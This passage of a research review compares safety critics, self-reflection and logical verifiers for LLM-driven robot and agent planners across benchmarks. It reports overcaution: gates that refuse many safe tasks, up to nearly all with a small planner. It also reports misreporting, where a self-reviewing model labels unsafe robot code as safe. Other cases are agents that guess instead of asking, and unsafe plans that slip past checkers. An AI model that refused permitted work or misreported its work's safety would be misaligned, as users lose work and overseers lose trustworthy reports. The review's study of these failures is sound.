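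The critic's prompt also assumes that the plan has failed to meet the success criteria. If only failed plans go to the critic, a plan that makes the toast but leaves the toaster on counts as a success and gets no feedback. That would explain why unsafe successes did not decrease in the main results. This is a guess, partly because the paper does not include a critic prompt for BEHAVIOR.

An ablation also removed the planner's safety rules. These are the results on the 50 BEHAVIOR tasks, in the same format as before.

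| Without safety guidelines | ReAct alone | 1 round of self-criticism | 1 critic round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 22 / 14 / **8** | 36 / 31 / **5** | 39 / 35 / **4** |
| Qwen3-32B | 18 / 12 / **6** | 23 / 11 / **12** | 24 / 12 / **12** |

This looks like a real improvement for GPT-4.1-Mini, which completed many more tasks and had half as many unsafe successes. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that replanning may have led the model to consider safety on its second attempt. With the same critic, Qwen3-32B completed six more tasks, but the number it completed safely did not rise and its unsafe successes doubled. The planners may differ in how well they turn a general comment into a safer plan, but a shift of four or six tasks out of 50 is weak evidence for this.

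GPT-4.1-Mini showed no comparable improvement on VirtualHome. Without the guidelines, its unsafe successes rose from 20 to 23 after one critic round. Qwen3-32B's fell from 24 to 23, but its row in the published table is identical to GPT-4.1-Mini's, so one of the rows may be a misprint.

Adding the guidelines to the planner's prompt reduced unsafe successes more than adding the critic did. With ReAct alone on BEHAVIOR, the guidelines cut unsafe successes from 8 to 0 for GPT-4.1-Mini and from 6 to 1 for Qwen3-32B. The three guidelines are to switch off anything the planner switched on, close anything it opened, and put the knife back. These are close to what the benchmark tests, such as the closed cabinet and switched-off sink in the stove task. The planners avoided hazards the prompt had described, but this does not mean they would spot others.

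*IS-Bench* found the same limitation more directly. Agents could generally follow the exact safety conditions when the prompt listed them, but their main weakness was recognising risks that nobody had pointed out. A critic could point out those risks, but only if it recognises them itself.

### One round of revision aimed at hazards

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested revision with a much more specific focus on safety. Its benchmark has 243 household tasks, with an average of 12 potential hazards and 96 objects per scene. To microwave a slice of potato, for example, the planner may have to remove a metal spoon from the microwave, choose a plate that isn't metal, and avoid an expired potato. Afterwards it must close the fridge and make sure the microwave is off. Every task has at least one safe solution, and a text-based simulator checks for hazards before each action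 and at the end.

In the comparison arm, the planner's prompt contained general safety guidelines and example plans that avoided hazards. The planner wrote one plan, which the simulator scored. In the reflection arm, the same model then reread its plan for hazards and rewrote it before the simulator ran it. The model received no simulator errors or other outside feedback, so this tests a round of self-criticism rather than a full simulator loop.

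Farag and colleagues report success, safety and safe success separately, which is enough to calculate all four outcomes. The table shows the results for six of their nine models, as numbers of tasks before and after reflection.

| | Safe successes | Unsafe successes | Safe failures | Unsafe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 130 → 155 | 70 → 36 | 18 → 21 | 25 → 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 185 → 190 | 43 → 29 | 8 → 16 | 7 → 8 |
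| GPT-4.1 | 101 → 109 | 73 → 56 | 37 → 38 | 32 → 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65 → 71 | 43 → 32 | 57 → 67 | 78 → 73 |
| GPT-5-mini | 129 → 117 | 65 → 31 | 19 → 53 | 30 → 42 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 → 26 | 17 → 20 | 79 → 79 | 109 → 118 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the most. Its safe success rate rose from 53.5% to 63.8%, and its unsafe runs, including failures, fell from 95 to 67. This is a safety gain in the strict sense, because hazards became rarer without a drop in safe completions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B also meet that standard, but by smaller margins. Each result comes from a single run, and an increase of five to eight safe completions could easily be chance.

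The safety rates of the three Qwen models, which are not in the table, barely changed, rising by about one percentage point at most. Their safe success rates fell by 0.7 to 3.6 points. Mistral 7B, one of the two weakest planners, became less safe and completed fewer tasks.

Safety examples and guidelines in the first prompt raised Claude's safe success rate more than revision did. The rate was 25.9% with ordinary examples and no guidelines, and 53.5% with the safety examples and guidelines, before any reflection. Reflection then added about 10 points. Attributing the full 38-point gain between the plain prompt and the final revised plan to reflection would overstate its effect.

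### When caution costs completed tasks

After reflection, GPT-5-mini's safety rate rose from 60.9% to 70.0%, but its success rate fell from 79.8% to 60.9%. It had 34 fewer unsafe successes, but also 12 fewer safe ones. The safety rate still rose because safe failures increased from 19 to 53. Someone who cares more about avoiding accidents than completing tasks might accept this trade.

The revision prompt may account for part of the loss. In the original planning prompt, Farag and colleagues explain several mechanics of the simulated world, including that the robot can carry only one object at a time and must open a closed container before taking something out. The revision prompt they print omits those mechanics and the example plans, although it includes the safety guidelines, the permitted actions and a reminder that the plan must still succeed. If a model adds a step to take a spoon out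 of the microwave, it must also add one to put the spoon down before the robot picks up the plate, or the plan will fail.

A similar trade-off between safety and task success appears without any revision. *IS-Bench* asked agents to reason explicitly about safety as they planned. Gemini 2.5 Pro then took 62.9% of the precautions needed before risky steps, up from 30.3%, but average task success across the models fell by 9.4%. This suggests that some of the loss in task success comes from attention to safety itself, perhaps because extra precautions make plans longer and add steps that can fail.

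Safety information does not always reduce task completion so much, however. In Farag and colleagues' study, adding the safety examples and guidelines to the first prompt left Claude's success rate at 82.3% and lowered GPT-5-mini's only from 83.1% to 79.8%. GPT-5-mini lost far more completions when it revised the plan than when it had the safety information from the start.

A planner that fails its tasks can also look more cautious than it is. With the plain prompt, Gemini 3 Pro and the much smaller Qwen3-4B had the same safety rate, 37.4%, but Gemini completed 93% of the tasks and Qwen3-4B completed 30%. Farag and colleagues warn that a weak planner may avoid hazards only because it strays from the task and handles irrelevant objects, so they compare different models by safe success.

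### Hazards during the task and hazards left behind

Most of the hazards that remained after reflection arose while the robot was working. On average across the nine models, 67% of the unsafe tasks had hazards only during execution, 19% only afterwards, and 14% both. For instance, the robot might slice food with a dirty knife or put a metal bowl in the microwave, and still finish with every appliance off and every door closed.

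This limits what the VestaBench results can show, because the benchmark checks only the final state. Revising plans with a critic could have removed or added dangerous intermediate steps without changing the score. If the pattern in Farag and colleagues' tasks holds more widely, many unsafe plans could pass a final-state check.

By contrast, in 62% of Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe tasks, the hazards appeared after execution, such as a cabinet left open or a stove left on. Feedback on the final state might therefore help Gemini more than it would help the other models, which mostly need feedback on dangerous steps along the way.

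Recognising a hazard was often easier for the models than planning around it. Farag and colleagues also asked each model whether single actions were safe, given a description of the surroundings. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate, at 92.6%, but only about half of its full plans were safe, with or without reflection. The plans average more than 20 steps, and throughout them the model has to keep track of which plate is dirty and which burner is on.

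Even after reflection, the models left 57% of the hazards they encountered unresolved. They resolved 32% with a corrective action, such as washing a plate, and 11% by choosing a safer object. Gemini resolved about 70%. For the three strongest models, however, reflection reduced high-severity hazards, such as running a microwave with a sponge inside, more than any other prompting method. The four outcome counts don't include severity, so this benefit doesn't show up in them.

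### Enforcing the rules instead of commenting on them

In *SafeRun*, Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied training plans for runners, who risk injury if a plan makes them overtrain. Their rules limit weekly distance, the length of each run and the amount of intense exercise. For example, intense sessions cannot fall on consecutive days or make up more than 10% of the week's distance.

They compared three methods with five language models. When the model wrote the schedule directly, with the safety rules in its prompt, an average of 79.1% of the plans obeyed every rule. When it could write and run its own code, 97.6% did. All of the plans were safe with the third method, in which the model only translated the runner's request into settings for a *solver*, a program that searches for a schedule satisfying fixed constraints.

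In one case, a runner asked for eight weeks of training at 50 kilometres a week, with one fast session each week. The model that wrote its own schedule planned only 35 kilometres a week, including a five-kilometre fast session. Intense running therefore made up 14.3% of the distance, which broke the 10% rule in all eight weeks. The solver produced the requested 50 kilometres a week, with exactly 10% at high intensity.

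Every method had a reported success rate of 100%, because Chen and colleagues kept only feasible requests and counted any valid plan produced within the allowed iterations as a success. A higher success rate therefore cannot explain the rise in safety. The rise also did not come at the expense of the runners' requests. A language model scored how well each plan followed its request, and the average was 69.2% for direct prompting, 80.3% for free code and 81.5% for the solver.

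The experiment provides little evidence about repeated revision, however, because Chen and colleagues allowed up to five iterations throughout and did not compare one iteration with several. In the solver method, the model receives feedback when the requested schedule cannot satisfy the constraints, and it then changes the request. The solver itself prevents unsafe plans. Its perfect score covers only the rules the programmers gave it, which they took from a coaching manual and say may need adjustment. GPT-5, a stronger model, reached 99.8% by direct prompting, so it had almost nothing to gain.

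### When feedback leads to safer plans

Feedback is more likely to help when it identifies an actual hazard. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a robot arm with three tasks: recycling, sorting fruit and preparing breakfast. GPT-4o wrote the robot's program. In one condition, its prompt contained the safety rules, and it reviewed its own code. In the other, five checking programs examined the simulated motion for problems such as collisions, excessive speed and gaps that could trap a hand, then returned a description of each problem with a hint for fixing it.

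Programs revised with feedback from simulated motion averaged 7.7 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for self-review. The self-reviewing model often stopped after two or three attempts and labelled its program safe, even when the arm would collide with something or move too fast. Its review might list a reduction in speed, for instance, while the motion remained unsafe. Such faults are hard to detect from code alone, so the simulator supplied information that the model lacked.

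These scores are less conclusive than they look. There were only three tasks, one of which ended in a tie, and the condition with simulator feedback used more attempts. The same five checks provided both the feedback and the score. One check concerned how much space the robot arm used, which Kim and colleagues count as performance rather than safety. The score also omits task completion, so a program that hardly moved the robot arm could score well.

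In a separate study, 18 people programmed the robot with or without the checks. Those who had the checks scored higher on the first two tasks (6.8 against 5.6 and 6.7 against 5.4), but the difference on the third could have been due to chance. Some automatic fixes put safety ahead of finishing the task. One participant said the robot got stuck trying to avoid hitting an object when the obvious solution was to move above it.

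Naming the hazard is not always enough, because the model must also be able to change the plan without breaking it. Claude's improvement and Mistral's decline in Farag and colleagues' study fit this explanation, but a model's general ability does not reliably predict whether reflection will help. GPT-5-mini planned better than Llama 3.3 70B, yet reflection reduced GPT-5-mini's safe completions and slightly increased Llama's.

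*SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an older study of software agents, gives even less support to the idea that stronger models always benefit. Its agents, which used tools such as a computer terminal and social media accounts, judged the safety of each action before taking it and reconsidered any that seemed unsafe. On one set of 50 risky scenarios, the share handled safely rose from 20% to 44% for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 34.7% to 26% for GPT-4o and from 38% to 28% for Gemini 1.5. Both larger models also became less safe on a second set, although GPT-4o's drop was under two percentage points.

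Zhou and colleagues give no task-success figures for the reflection arm, so some of Llama's safety gain may come from agents doing less. GPT-4o also judged which actions were safe, and its agreement with human judges was only moderate. The results still show that asking a model to reconsider its actions can make it less safe.

Some systems combine hazard-specific feedback with other protections, which makes it harder to tell what produced their gains. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (2025) reports far fewer violations in tasks with several robots, with little loss of efficiency. Its system adds a second language model to plan for safety and a third to judge the result, but it also adds a low-level controller that enforces safety limits on the robots' movements. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), a planner that received explanations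 of each hazard took no hazardous actions and met 77.3% of its goal conditions. The planner may have learned to repair its plans from those explanations, or the system's checker may have blocked the remaining unsafe plans.

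## Does the safety come from revising plans or from rejecting them?

In the experiment that separates the two most clearly, rejecting plans removed the hazards without revision. Explaining the rejections then let the planner finish more tasks. But another arm of the same experiment also removed the hazards, using one explanation and no final check, so the safety gain can't be attributed to rejection alone.

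The effects of revising and rejecting plans are easy to confuse because the same feedback can be used for both. The workflow in *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) uses errors from an industrial robot simulator both to accept or reject a program and to guide the model's next attempt.

### What blocking does to the four outcomes

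A gate that blocks a plan and ends the task can only turn other outcomes into safe failures. In the first section's invented example, the planner without a loop has 30 safe successes, 10 unsafe successes, 50 safe failures and 10 unsafe failures in 100 tasks. A gate that blocked every unsafe plan and no others would leave 30 safe successes and 70 safe failures. The safety rate would rise from 80% to 100%, but the robot would not finish any more tasks safely.

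That is still a safety gain in the strict sense, because there are fewer hazards and no fewer safe completions. A less accurate gate can fail this test. If it catches 90% of the unsafe plans but also blocks 20% of the safe ones, the planner ends up with 24 safe successes, one unsafe success, 74 safe failures and one unsafe failure. Hazards fall from 20 to 2, but the robot no longer does six chores it would have completed safely.

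When safe completions rise, the planner must be revising its plans or at least generating new ones, because rejecting a plan doesn't complete a task. When hazards fall but completions stay flat or drop, rejecting unsafe plans could be enough to explain the result.

### A checker with three answers

*VIRF*, the system in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, has a logical reasoner as its checker. The reasoner steps through a plan in a symbolic model of a kitchen, updates the facts after each action, and tests whether the new state matches any formal definition of a danger. It has three possible answers:

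- If the plan is safe, VIRF releases it for execution.
- If the plan is unsafe, the planner receives a diagnostic report and writes another plan.
- If the answer depends on a missing fact, VIRF asks the user and adds the reply to its description of the scene.

The reasoner has a third answer because it doesn't treat an unrecorded fact as false. If nobody has recorded what a spray bottle contains, it can't assume the contents are harmless. The published rates don't include how often VIRF had to ask.

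Suppose the task is to heat soup, and the planner proposes putting the pot in the microwave. Picking up the pot, opening the door, putting the pot inside and closing the door all pass the check, but switching the microwave on fails. The scene description doesn't have to list the pot as metal, because a background rule supplies that fact. The diagnostic report gives the number of the failed step, the rule it broke, and the facts that triggered the rule: the microwave is on, the pot is inside it, and the pot is metal. The report also includes a suggested correction and an instruction to abort if no safe plan exists. In the paper's example, the planner pours the soup into a glass bowl and heats that.

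VIRF's reasoner returns an "unsafe" verdict both when it finds a danger and when an action's preconditions fail, for instance when the robot tries to handle an object it hasn't located yet. So some of the plans rejected in the results below just wouldn't have worked.

### Separating the block from the explanation

VIRF was tested on 210 SafeAgentBench tasks in 28 simulated kitchens, with Gemini 2.5 as the planner. The robot should carry out some of the tasks and refuse others. A version whose only feedback was a generic notice that the plan was invalid was also tested, to isolate the effect of the explanation.

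The table's first column is the percentage of final plans with at least one unsafe action. The other three divide up the tasks that a robot could do safely, also as percentages. The paper defines its completion rate over tasks in general, but VIRF could hardly have completed 77.3% of them if it should have refused many, so the table treats the rate as a share of the safe tasks. The third column is 100% minus the second and fourth.

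| | Hazardous plans | Safe tasks refused | Attempted but not completed | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone, direct answer | 11.9 | 16.5 | 26.7 | 56.8 |
| Planner alone, reasoning first | 9.8 | 14.4 | 26.5 | 59.1 |
| Planner with a language-model critic | 7.6 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 57.3 |
| VIRF, bare rejection | 0.0 | 33.0 | 3.6 | 63.4 |
| VIRF, full report | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.5 | 77.3 |

Rejecting plans without an explanation already eliminated the hazards. Adding the explanation raised task completion by 13.9 points and lowered over-refusal by 12.8 points. Because these changes are nearly equal, the explanation seems to have helped almost entirely by keeping the planner from refusing tasks it could do.

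Bare rejection also produced slightly more completions than the planner alone, even though it doubled the refusals. This version let the planner try again after each rejection, and its verifier caught impossible steps as well as dangerous ones. A gate that only blocked plans could not have increased completions. Failed attempts at safe tasks fell from about 27% to under 4%.

The explanation did not undo all of the over-refusal. The planner refused 20.2% of the safe tasks under the full loop, compared with 14.4% to 16.5% without any verifier. VIRF still completed more of the safe tasks because the plans it released nearly always worked.

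It is less clear which part of VIRF's full report made the difference. VIRF's developers credit the causal explanation, but the full report also contains a suggested correction, and the bare notice contains neither. In Ray and Goyal's text-based games, most of the benefit came from the list of acceptable alternatives. Testing a version of VIRF that explains the danger without suggesting a fix would help settle this.

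### An explanation without a gate

The gate had already reduced hazards to zero, so the explanation could not reduce them further. The table therefore doesn't show that the gate supplied all of the safety, although it looks that way. To find out whether explanations can make plans safer, we need to test a planner that receives one and whose plans are then run without a final check.

The VIRF paper reports a similar test. The researchers ran VIRF's verifier on the tasks the planner had failed when it reasoned before planning, then gave the planner one diagnostic report as a hint for a second attempt, with no further loop. Hazardous plans fell from 9.8% to zero, and completion rose from 59.1% to 76.8%, within a percentage point of the full system's rate. Over-refusal stayed at 14.4%, lower than in either version of the loop.

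A single specific explanation made the next draft safer, even though nothing checked that draft for mistakes. Feedback thus improved safety by repairing the plan, which qualifies the simpler view that gates provide safety and feedback only helps complete tasks. In this experiment, either a gate or feedback alone was enough to bring hazards to zero.

This experimental arm gave the planner a second chance at failed tasks, including safe ones it had wrongly refused, which a robot in a kitchen couldn't identify without an answer key. The second chance doesn't seem to have recovered those refusals, since the refusal rate did not change, so the extra completions apparently came from tasks where the plan had gone wrong. The hint also came from the same verifier that runs the full loop, so this arm replaced only the gate.

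### Rules without a loop

Much of the benefit required no feedback. When VIRF's developers translated the safety rules into plain English and put them in the planner's prompt, hazardous plans fell from 11.9% to 0.9% and completion rose from 56.8% to 70.5%. The remaining 0.9% is at most two plans across 210 tasks, but they argue that it proves the need for active verification. The result agrees better with VestaBench, where written guidelines reduced unsafe successes more than a critic did, than with that argument.

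The language-model critic, modelled on an earlier system called SAFER, had no such rules. It averaged about two rounds per completed task, and hazardous plans fell only from 11.9% to 7.6%, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.

The content of the rules mattered more than whether a loop enforced them. VIRF's full set has 114 rules. A language model drafted 92 from about 40 safety documents, such as food-hygiene guides and fire-department leaflets, and three experts checked them. Another nine describe how actions work, and the developers wrote the remaining 13 by hand to cover general common sense. They also tested the document-based rules and the common-sense rules separately.

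| | Hazardous plans | Safe tasks refused | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document rules only | 11.0 | 15.5 | 57.8 |
| Hand-written rules only | 1.0 | 23.7 | 70.4 |
| Full set | 0.0 | 20.2 | 77.3 |

With only the document rules, VIRF was about as unsafe as a planner with no verifier. Its developers attribute this to safety documents leaving out what every reader already knows. A leaflet on grease fires, for example, has little reason to warn against throwing dishes. In the developers' audit of the benchmark, about 45% of the hazardous situations came from simple acts such as throwing, breaking, dirtying or dropping something.

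The document rules also had little opportunity to help in this benchmark. More than a quarter of them concern food safety or chemicals, and the simulator contains no raw meat and no children. The 11.0% shows that a verifier, a gate and a full explanation add nothing when the rules don't cover the hazards present, but such rules might still help in a real kitchen.

VIRF's planner had a detailed description of the scene that the planners without a verifier lacked, but the description on its own seems to have contributed little to VIRF's higher scores. The version with only document rules was the same system with fewer rules, so it had the description too, and it did no better than the planners without a verifier.

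### What the zero rests on

That description was more accurate than a robot would normally have. To test the reasoning separately from the vision, VIRF's developers photographed each scene from three to five angles, merged the results with a program, and had a person correct the remaining errors. Their automatic vision system scored 76.3% for naming objects correctly in a test on 30 scenes. Even if its reasoning were correct, a gate that relied on that system would sometimes judge plans against a wrong description of the kitchen.

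It is harder to tell who decided that a plan was hazardous, because the paper describes no scorer separate from the verifier. If the verifier's own rules were used for scoring, a score of zero would be guaranteed, since VIRF only releases plans that the verifier has passed.

One result suggests that the hazard rate was not measured by the loop's own safety checks. With a weaker planner, Qwen-72B, the full system had a hazard rate of 1.3%. The loop's own checks would have given a rate of zero, so something else must have flagged those plans. But even a separate score would not have been fully independent, because the developers influenced both the safety rules and the labels used for scoring. They corrected the benchmark's safety labels themselves, for example by marking tasks that microwave a whole potato as unsafe because the potato might burst.

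VIRF's planner went ahead with 12.1% of the tasks it should have refused, yet none of its plans counted as hazardous. This gap is unexplained, but the planner may have found harmless versions of those tasks, or the hazard score may have missed some hazards.

### Planners that cannot use the explanation

Rejecting unsafe plans protects the user however bad the planner is, as long as the checker is right. Revising them also requires a planner that can act on the checker's feedback. With Qwen-72B, VIRF cut hazardous plans from 11.0% to 1.3% and raised completion from 32.0% to 47.6%, but it refused 30.1% of safe tasks, while the planner alone refused none. With a single diagnosis instead of the loop, the planner produced 0.9% hazardous plans, completed 42.0% of tasks and refused no safe tasks.

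With the much smaller Qwen-7B, VIRF produced no hazardous plans and completed no tasks. It refused 97.9% of the tasks it could have done safely. The explanations were as detailed as before, but VIRF behaved like the idle planner in the first section.

The choice between the full loop and a single diagnosis therefore depends on how bad a wrong refusal would be. With Qwen-72B, the full loop completed about six more tasks per hundred than a single diagnosis did, but it refused thirty that a single diagnosis would have attempted.

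### Revision with no final block

When a system revises unsafe plans but releases the last one regardless, the remaining violations show how many a rejection step would still need to catch. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) describes a system close to this. A language model assigns factory tasks to several robots, a formal verifier checks for broken safety rules, and the model uses the details of any violations to replan.

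In three scenarios of increasing size, the share of safety rules that the plans satisfied rose from 50% to 92.5%, from 75.9% to 91.7%, and from 50% to 86.3%. The model had the rules in plain language from the start, so written rules were clearly not enough here, unlike in VIRF's kitchens. The paper attributes the remaining violations to the model's need to interpret the verifier's feedback before it can correct anything.

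These percentages are of rules obeyed. The share of plans that obeyed every rule can't be higher, and is probably lower, because a plan fails if it breaks even one. A final check could have rejected every plan that still broke a rule, since the verifier had already identified them, but the factory would then have had no plan for those jobs. Each check also took longer on larger jobs, with the average rising from 0.1 seconds in the smallest scenario to 25 seconds in the largest. The average number of repair attempts rose from 1.8 to 3.9.

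SAFER, the multi-robot system from *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics*, also relies on revising plans. Its safety model flags hazards, such as a drone about to land on a counter where an arm is working. Its judge scores the finished plan against 15 risk criteria but doesn't block it.

After the safety comments, SAFER's plans with GPT-4o still averaged between 16.8 and 20.4 violations per task, depending on the scene. In four of the five scenes, that was more than one violation per step. With DeepSeek-R1 the averages were lower, from 5.8 to 12.8. The test covered 40 tasks and measured only the number of steps and violations, so it can't show whether safer plans also completed the tasks. A language model counted the violations, and the totals depend on how strictly it applied the criteria.

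SAFER's low-level controller neither blocks a plan nor asks the planner to revise it. It uses a *control barrier function*, which adjusts the robot's movements as they happen. Let *h* be a safety margin, such as an arm's distance from an obstacle minus the smallest distance allowed. The robot is safe while *h* ≥ 0. In the simplest case, the controller chooses the command closest to the planned one that satisfies

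d*h*/d*t* + γ*h* ≥ 0

where γ is a positive constant. If γ is 1 per second, an arm with half a metre to spare may close the gap at up to half a metre per second. With ten centimetres to spare it may move at only ten centimetres per second, and at the limit it can't approach any further. The plan stays as written while the motion slows down or bends away. Since SAFER's violation counts come from a model that scores plans, this controller can't have lowered them. They reflect the planning and the comments alone.

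Industrial manuals are another source of rules. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes MaCoPlanner, which converts manuals into a structured format and checks each sequence of actions against the prescribed procedure and the permitted changes of state. For a system like this, a low rate of violations in the final plans could mean that the planner repaired its mistakes or that the checker discarded the plans containing them. Counting the discarded plans would show which had happened.

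### When no revision can make a task safe

In PerceptTwin, the system from Gauthier and colleagues, safety comes from revising plans on some tasks and from rejecting them on others. The robot's map contains a description, images and a cloud of measured points for each object. PerceptTwin finds a similar 3D model in a database or generates one from the images, then puts it where the robot saw the original. A language model then decides which skills apply to the object, such as opening or slicing. Building a scene with about 30 objects took around five minutes with database models and an hour with generated ones.

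The planner can use up to five rounds of feedback, made up of precondition errors and comments from the critic, a GPT-5 model that Gauthier and colleagues call a judge.

Gauthier and colleagues ran five ordinary tasks, two with blocks and three with vegetables, five times each, for 25 runs per planner. The success rate rose from 24% to 88% for GPT-5, from 8% to 48% for GPT-5 Mini, and from 0% to 12% for GPT-5 Nano.

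The study did not test redrawing plans without feedback, but we can estimate how well that might have worked. Five rounds of feedback allow six plans. If each new plan had an independent 24% chance of success, at least one of the six would succeed 81% of the time, which is close to the 88% GPT-5 reached with feedback. The same calculation gives 39% for GPT-5 Mini, which reached 48% with feedback.

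These estimates are upper limits, because the tasks differ in difficulty. The hardest task was to slice an onion and a pepper and put them in a cooler, which takes at least 17 steps. On that task, GPT-5 went from no successes in five runs to four. Redrawing alone would have been unlikely to do that, so the feedback probably helped, at least on long tasks.

Safety is harder to assess from these results because Gauthier and colleagues report it only through the judge's verdicts. On the vegetable-slicing task, the judge intervened seven times because a knife was used too close to a person. It recommended moving away or making more room before cutting, which is advice a planner can act on. The researchers checked all of the judge's final answers by hand and found them accurate on the ordinary tasks, apart from the invented requirement about a box. That check makes the verdicts more credible,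 although the researchers were evaluating their own system on a small number of runs.

A sixth task disguised a harmful request as make-believe. The planners wrote plans that would have caused the harm, and some plans were still unsafe after the feedback. The judge reliably flagged these, so none would have reached a robot. It sometimes labeled unsafe plans "incorrect" instead of "unsafe", but either label blocks the plan.

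Revising the plan could not help here because the goal itself was dangerous. A planner can cut an onion further away from somebody's hand, but changing the steps can't make a harmful outcome acceptable. If the planner doesn't refuse such a goal, only the gate can block the plan. For these cases, VIRF's report includes an instruction to abort when no safe plan exists.

### The price of a gate

A checker that blocks harmful tasks will also block some harmless ones. *SafePlan* (2025) used 127 safe tasks and 494 unsafe ones to test a checker that decides whether a robot should accept a task. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the checker rejected 92.9% of the unsafe tasks and accepted 70.9% of the safe ones, so it turned away about 37 safe tasks and let through about 35 unsafe ones.

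The overall accuracy was 88.4%, but a gate that refused everything would have scored 79.5%, because about four fifths of the test tasks were unsafe. In households, most requests are presumably safe. If 50 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and the gate performed as it did in the test, it would correctly refuse about 46 requests and wrongly refuse about 276, so around six in seven of its refusals would be mistakes. People who live with such a robot might well switch the gate off.

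Gemini was still more selective with SafePlan, accepting safe tasks at 10 times the rate of unsafe ones, compared with only 1.63 times without it. Comparing gates with similar catch rates is more useful, and it shows that the explanation matters: with it, VIRF's refusals of safe tasks fell from 33.0% to 20.2% while its hazard rate stayed at zero.

Sometimes a planner shouldn't accept or reject a task as a whole. In one of VIRF's demonstrations, the robot is told to scrub a dirty sink with the available cleaners, which are bleach and ammonia. The planner without a verifier uses both. VIRF refuses the task on the grounds that the instruction is ambiguous and could lead to a toxic mixture. That avoids the danger, but the robot could have moved one bottle out of the way and cleaned the sink with the other.

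*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tested SafePlan and two other defences that judge each instruction or plan as a whole. The test used instructions that combine a legitimate request with a harmful one, such as watering the plants and then emptying the can over a power strip. The defences had scored above 80% for handling instructions correctly on a benchmark with no legitimate requests, where full refusal was always right, but they scored only 16% to 20% on the mixed instructions.

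When these gates accepted a mixed instruction, they let the harmful part through, and when they rejected it, they blocked the harmless request to water the plants. The paper's own graph-based planner also wrote a correct plan for each of 40 purely safe instructions, so a planner can avoid over-refusal at least on a small set of clear cases.

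## How do unsafe plans get past a simulator or critic?

A gate can stop only the plans that its checker detects as unsafe, so unsafe plans can get through even if the planner doesn't exploit the checker. The checker can't detect some hazards at all, so it always passes them. It catches other hazards most of the time, but a planner that keeps submitting drafts may eventually get one through by chance.

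In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) survey research on robots that handle objects over many steps. They conclude that verification can show only that a plan fits the facts and rules someone has encoded. The plan may still rely on incomplete facts or an outdated view of the room, or lack necessary assumptions about physical contact.

### Hazards the simulator cannot represent

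Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation*, used a language model to simulate a drone. One model writes the flight code, a second reads the code and describes the path the drone would take, and a third compares that path with the task. The cycle repeats until the path matches the task or the rounds run out. In one example, the drone faces north and has to fly a square, starting straight ahead. The first version of the code sends it east. The third model reports the mismatch between the described path and the task, and the revised code sends the drone north.

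The simulation was more than 97.5% accurate against two standard drone simulators. But Wang and colleagues define a correct flight by the change in position along three axes and the change in heading for each movement, so a drone that flew a perfect square at head height through a group of people would count as a complete success. In tests with real drones and ground robots, at least 87.5% of tasks succeeded, which suggests that the simulated paths carry over to real robots fairly well. Those tests also measured whether the robot carried out the right actions, not whether it endangered anyone.

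The mug example in the first section has the same gap if the simulator doesn't record that the mug contains boiling water.

### Rules nobody wrote

A simulator may also record a fact that no rule mentions. The rules VIRF took from safety documents did little on their own because they left out common sense. Kim and colleagues' survey describes the same problem in systems that translate instructions into formal constraints. If the translation misses a safety requirement the user took for granted, a planner can satisfy every written constraint and still do something the user would consider dangerous.

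Even a written rule may have no effect if the simulator can't produce the condition that triggers it. Suppose the robot must switch off the burner if the pan smokes. In a simulator that doesn't model smoke, the pan never smokes, so every plan satisfies the rule, including one that leaves oil on full heat. Logicians call this *vacuous satisfaction*, and Kim and colleagues list it among the remaining weaknesses of formal specifications. Developers could check for it by counting how often each rule's condition comes true in simulation.

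Missing details in a request cause similar trouble. In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models as software agents on 570 tasks with imitation tools. In one task, the user asks for theatre tickets for "the product leads", to be paid for with the card "we used last time". The user hasn't said who the product leads are, and the account has several saved cards. The agent should ask, but in the run they show, it guesses and completes the booking. The booking would pass a precondition check because the agent is logged in and the card exists.

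On average, the models handled 7.35% of these ambiguous tasks safely, the lowest rate among the benchmark's nine types of risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model overall, handled 5.88% safely.

### Danger on the way to a safe ending

A check of the final state misses any hazard that is gone by the time the plan ends. For example, a software agent might make a private folder public, copy a file from it, and restore the original setting. The folder is private again at the end, but a stranger could have opened it while it was public. Farag and colleagues found that most unsafe plans for household tasks had hazards only during execution.

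LPS-BENCH avoids this problem by having a language model read the complete record of a run and judge it against criteria written for that task. In an audit of 216 runs, two human annotators agreed on 210, and the model gave the same verdict on 202 of those.

Checking after every action helps, but it can miss what happens during an action. A simulator that updates once per step may treat "carry the knife to the counter" as a single change of location. The knife is safe at the start and end, but the simulator has no record of how close the knife came to somebody's face in between.

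### A room that differs from its simulation

If a robot's vision system labels a bottle of bleach as water, a rule about bleach won't apply. VIRF names objects correctly 76.3% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would name all the objects in a three-object plan correctly only 44% of the time.

A correct description can also go out of date. LPS-BENCH includes tasks in which an attacker exploits the delay between an agent's check and its action, so that the agent acts on old information. The models handled 31.4% of these tasks safely. The same problem can occur in a home without an attacker, for example when a child walks into the kitchen after the scan.

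Physical properties are harder still to observe. Kim and colleagues describe a cabinet door that looks accessible but is jammed inside, and an object too heavy for the robot's chosen skill. A plan involving either would pass a check that records only whether the door is reachable and the hand is free. In the mug task, the safest plan was to set the mug on the counter beside the fridge before opening the fridge door. If the real door sticks, the robot may pull harder until the door flies open and knocks the mug to the floor.

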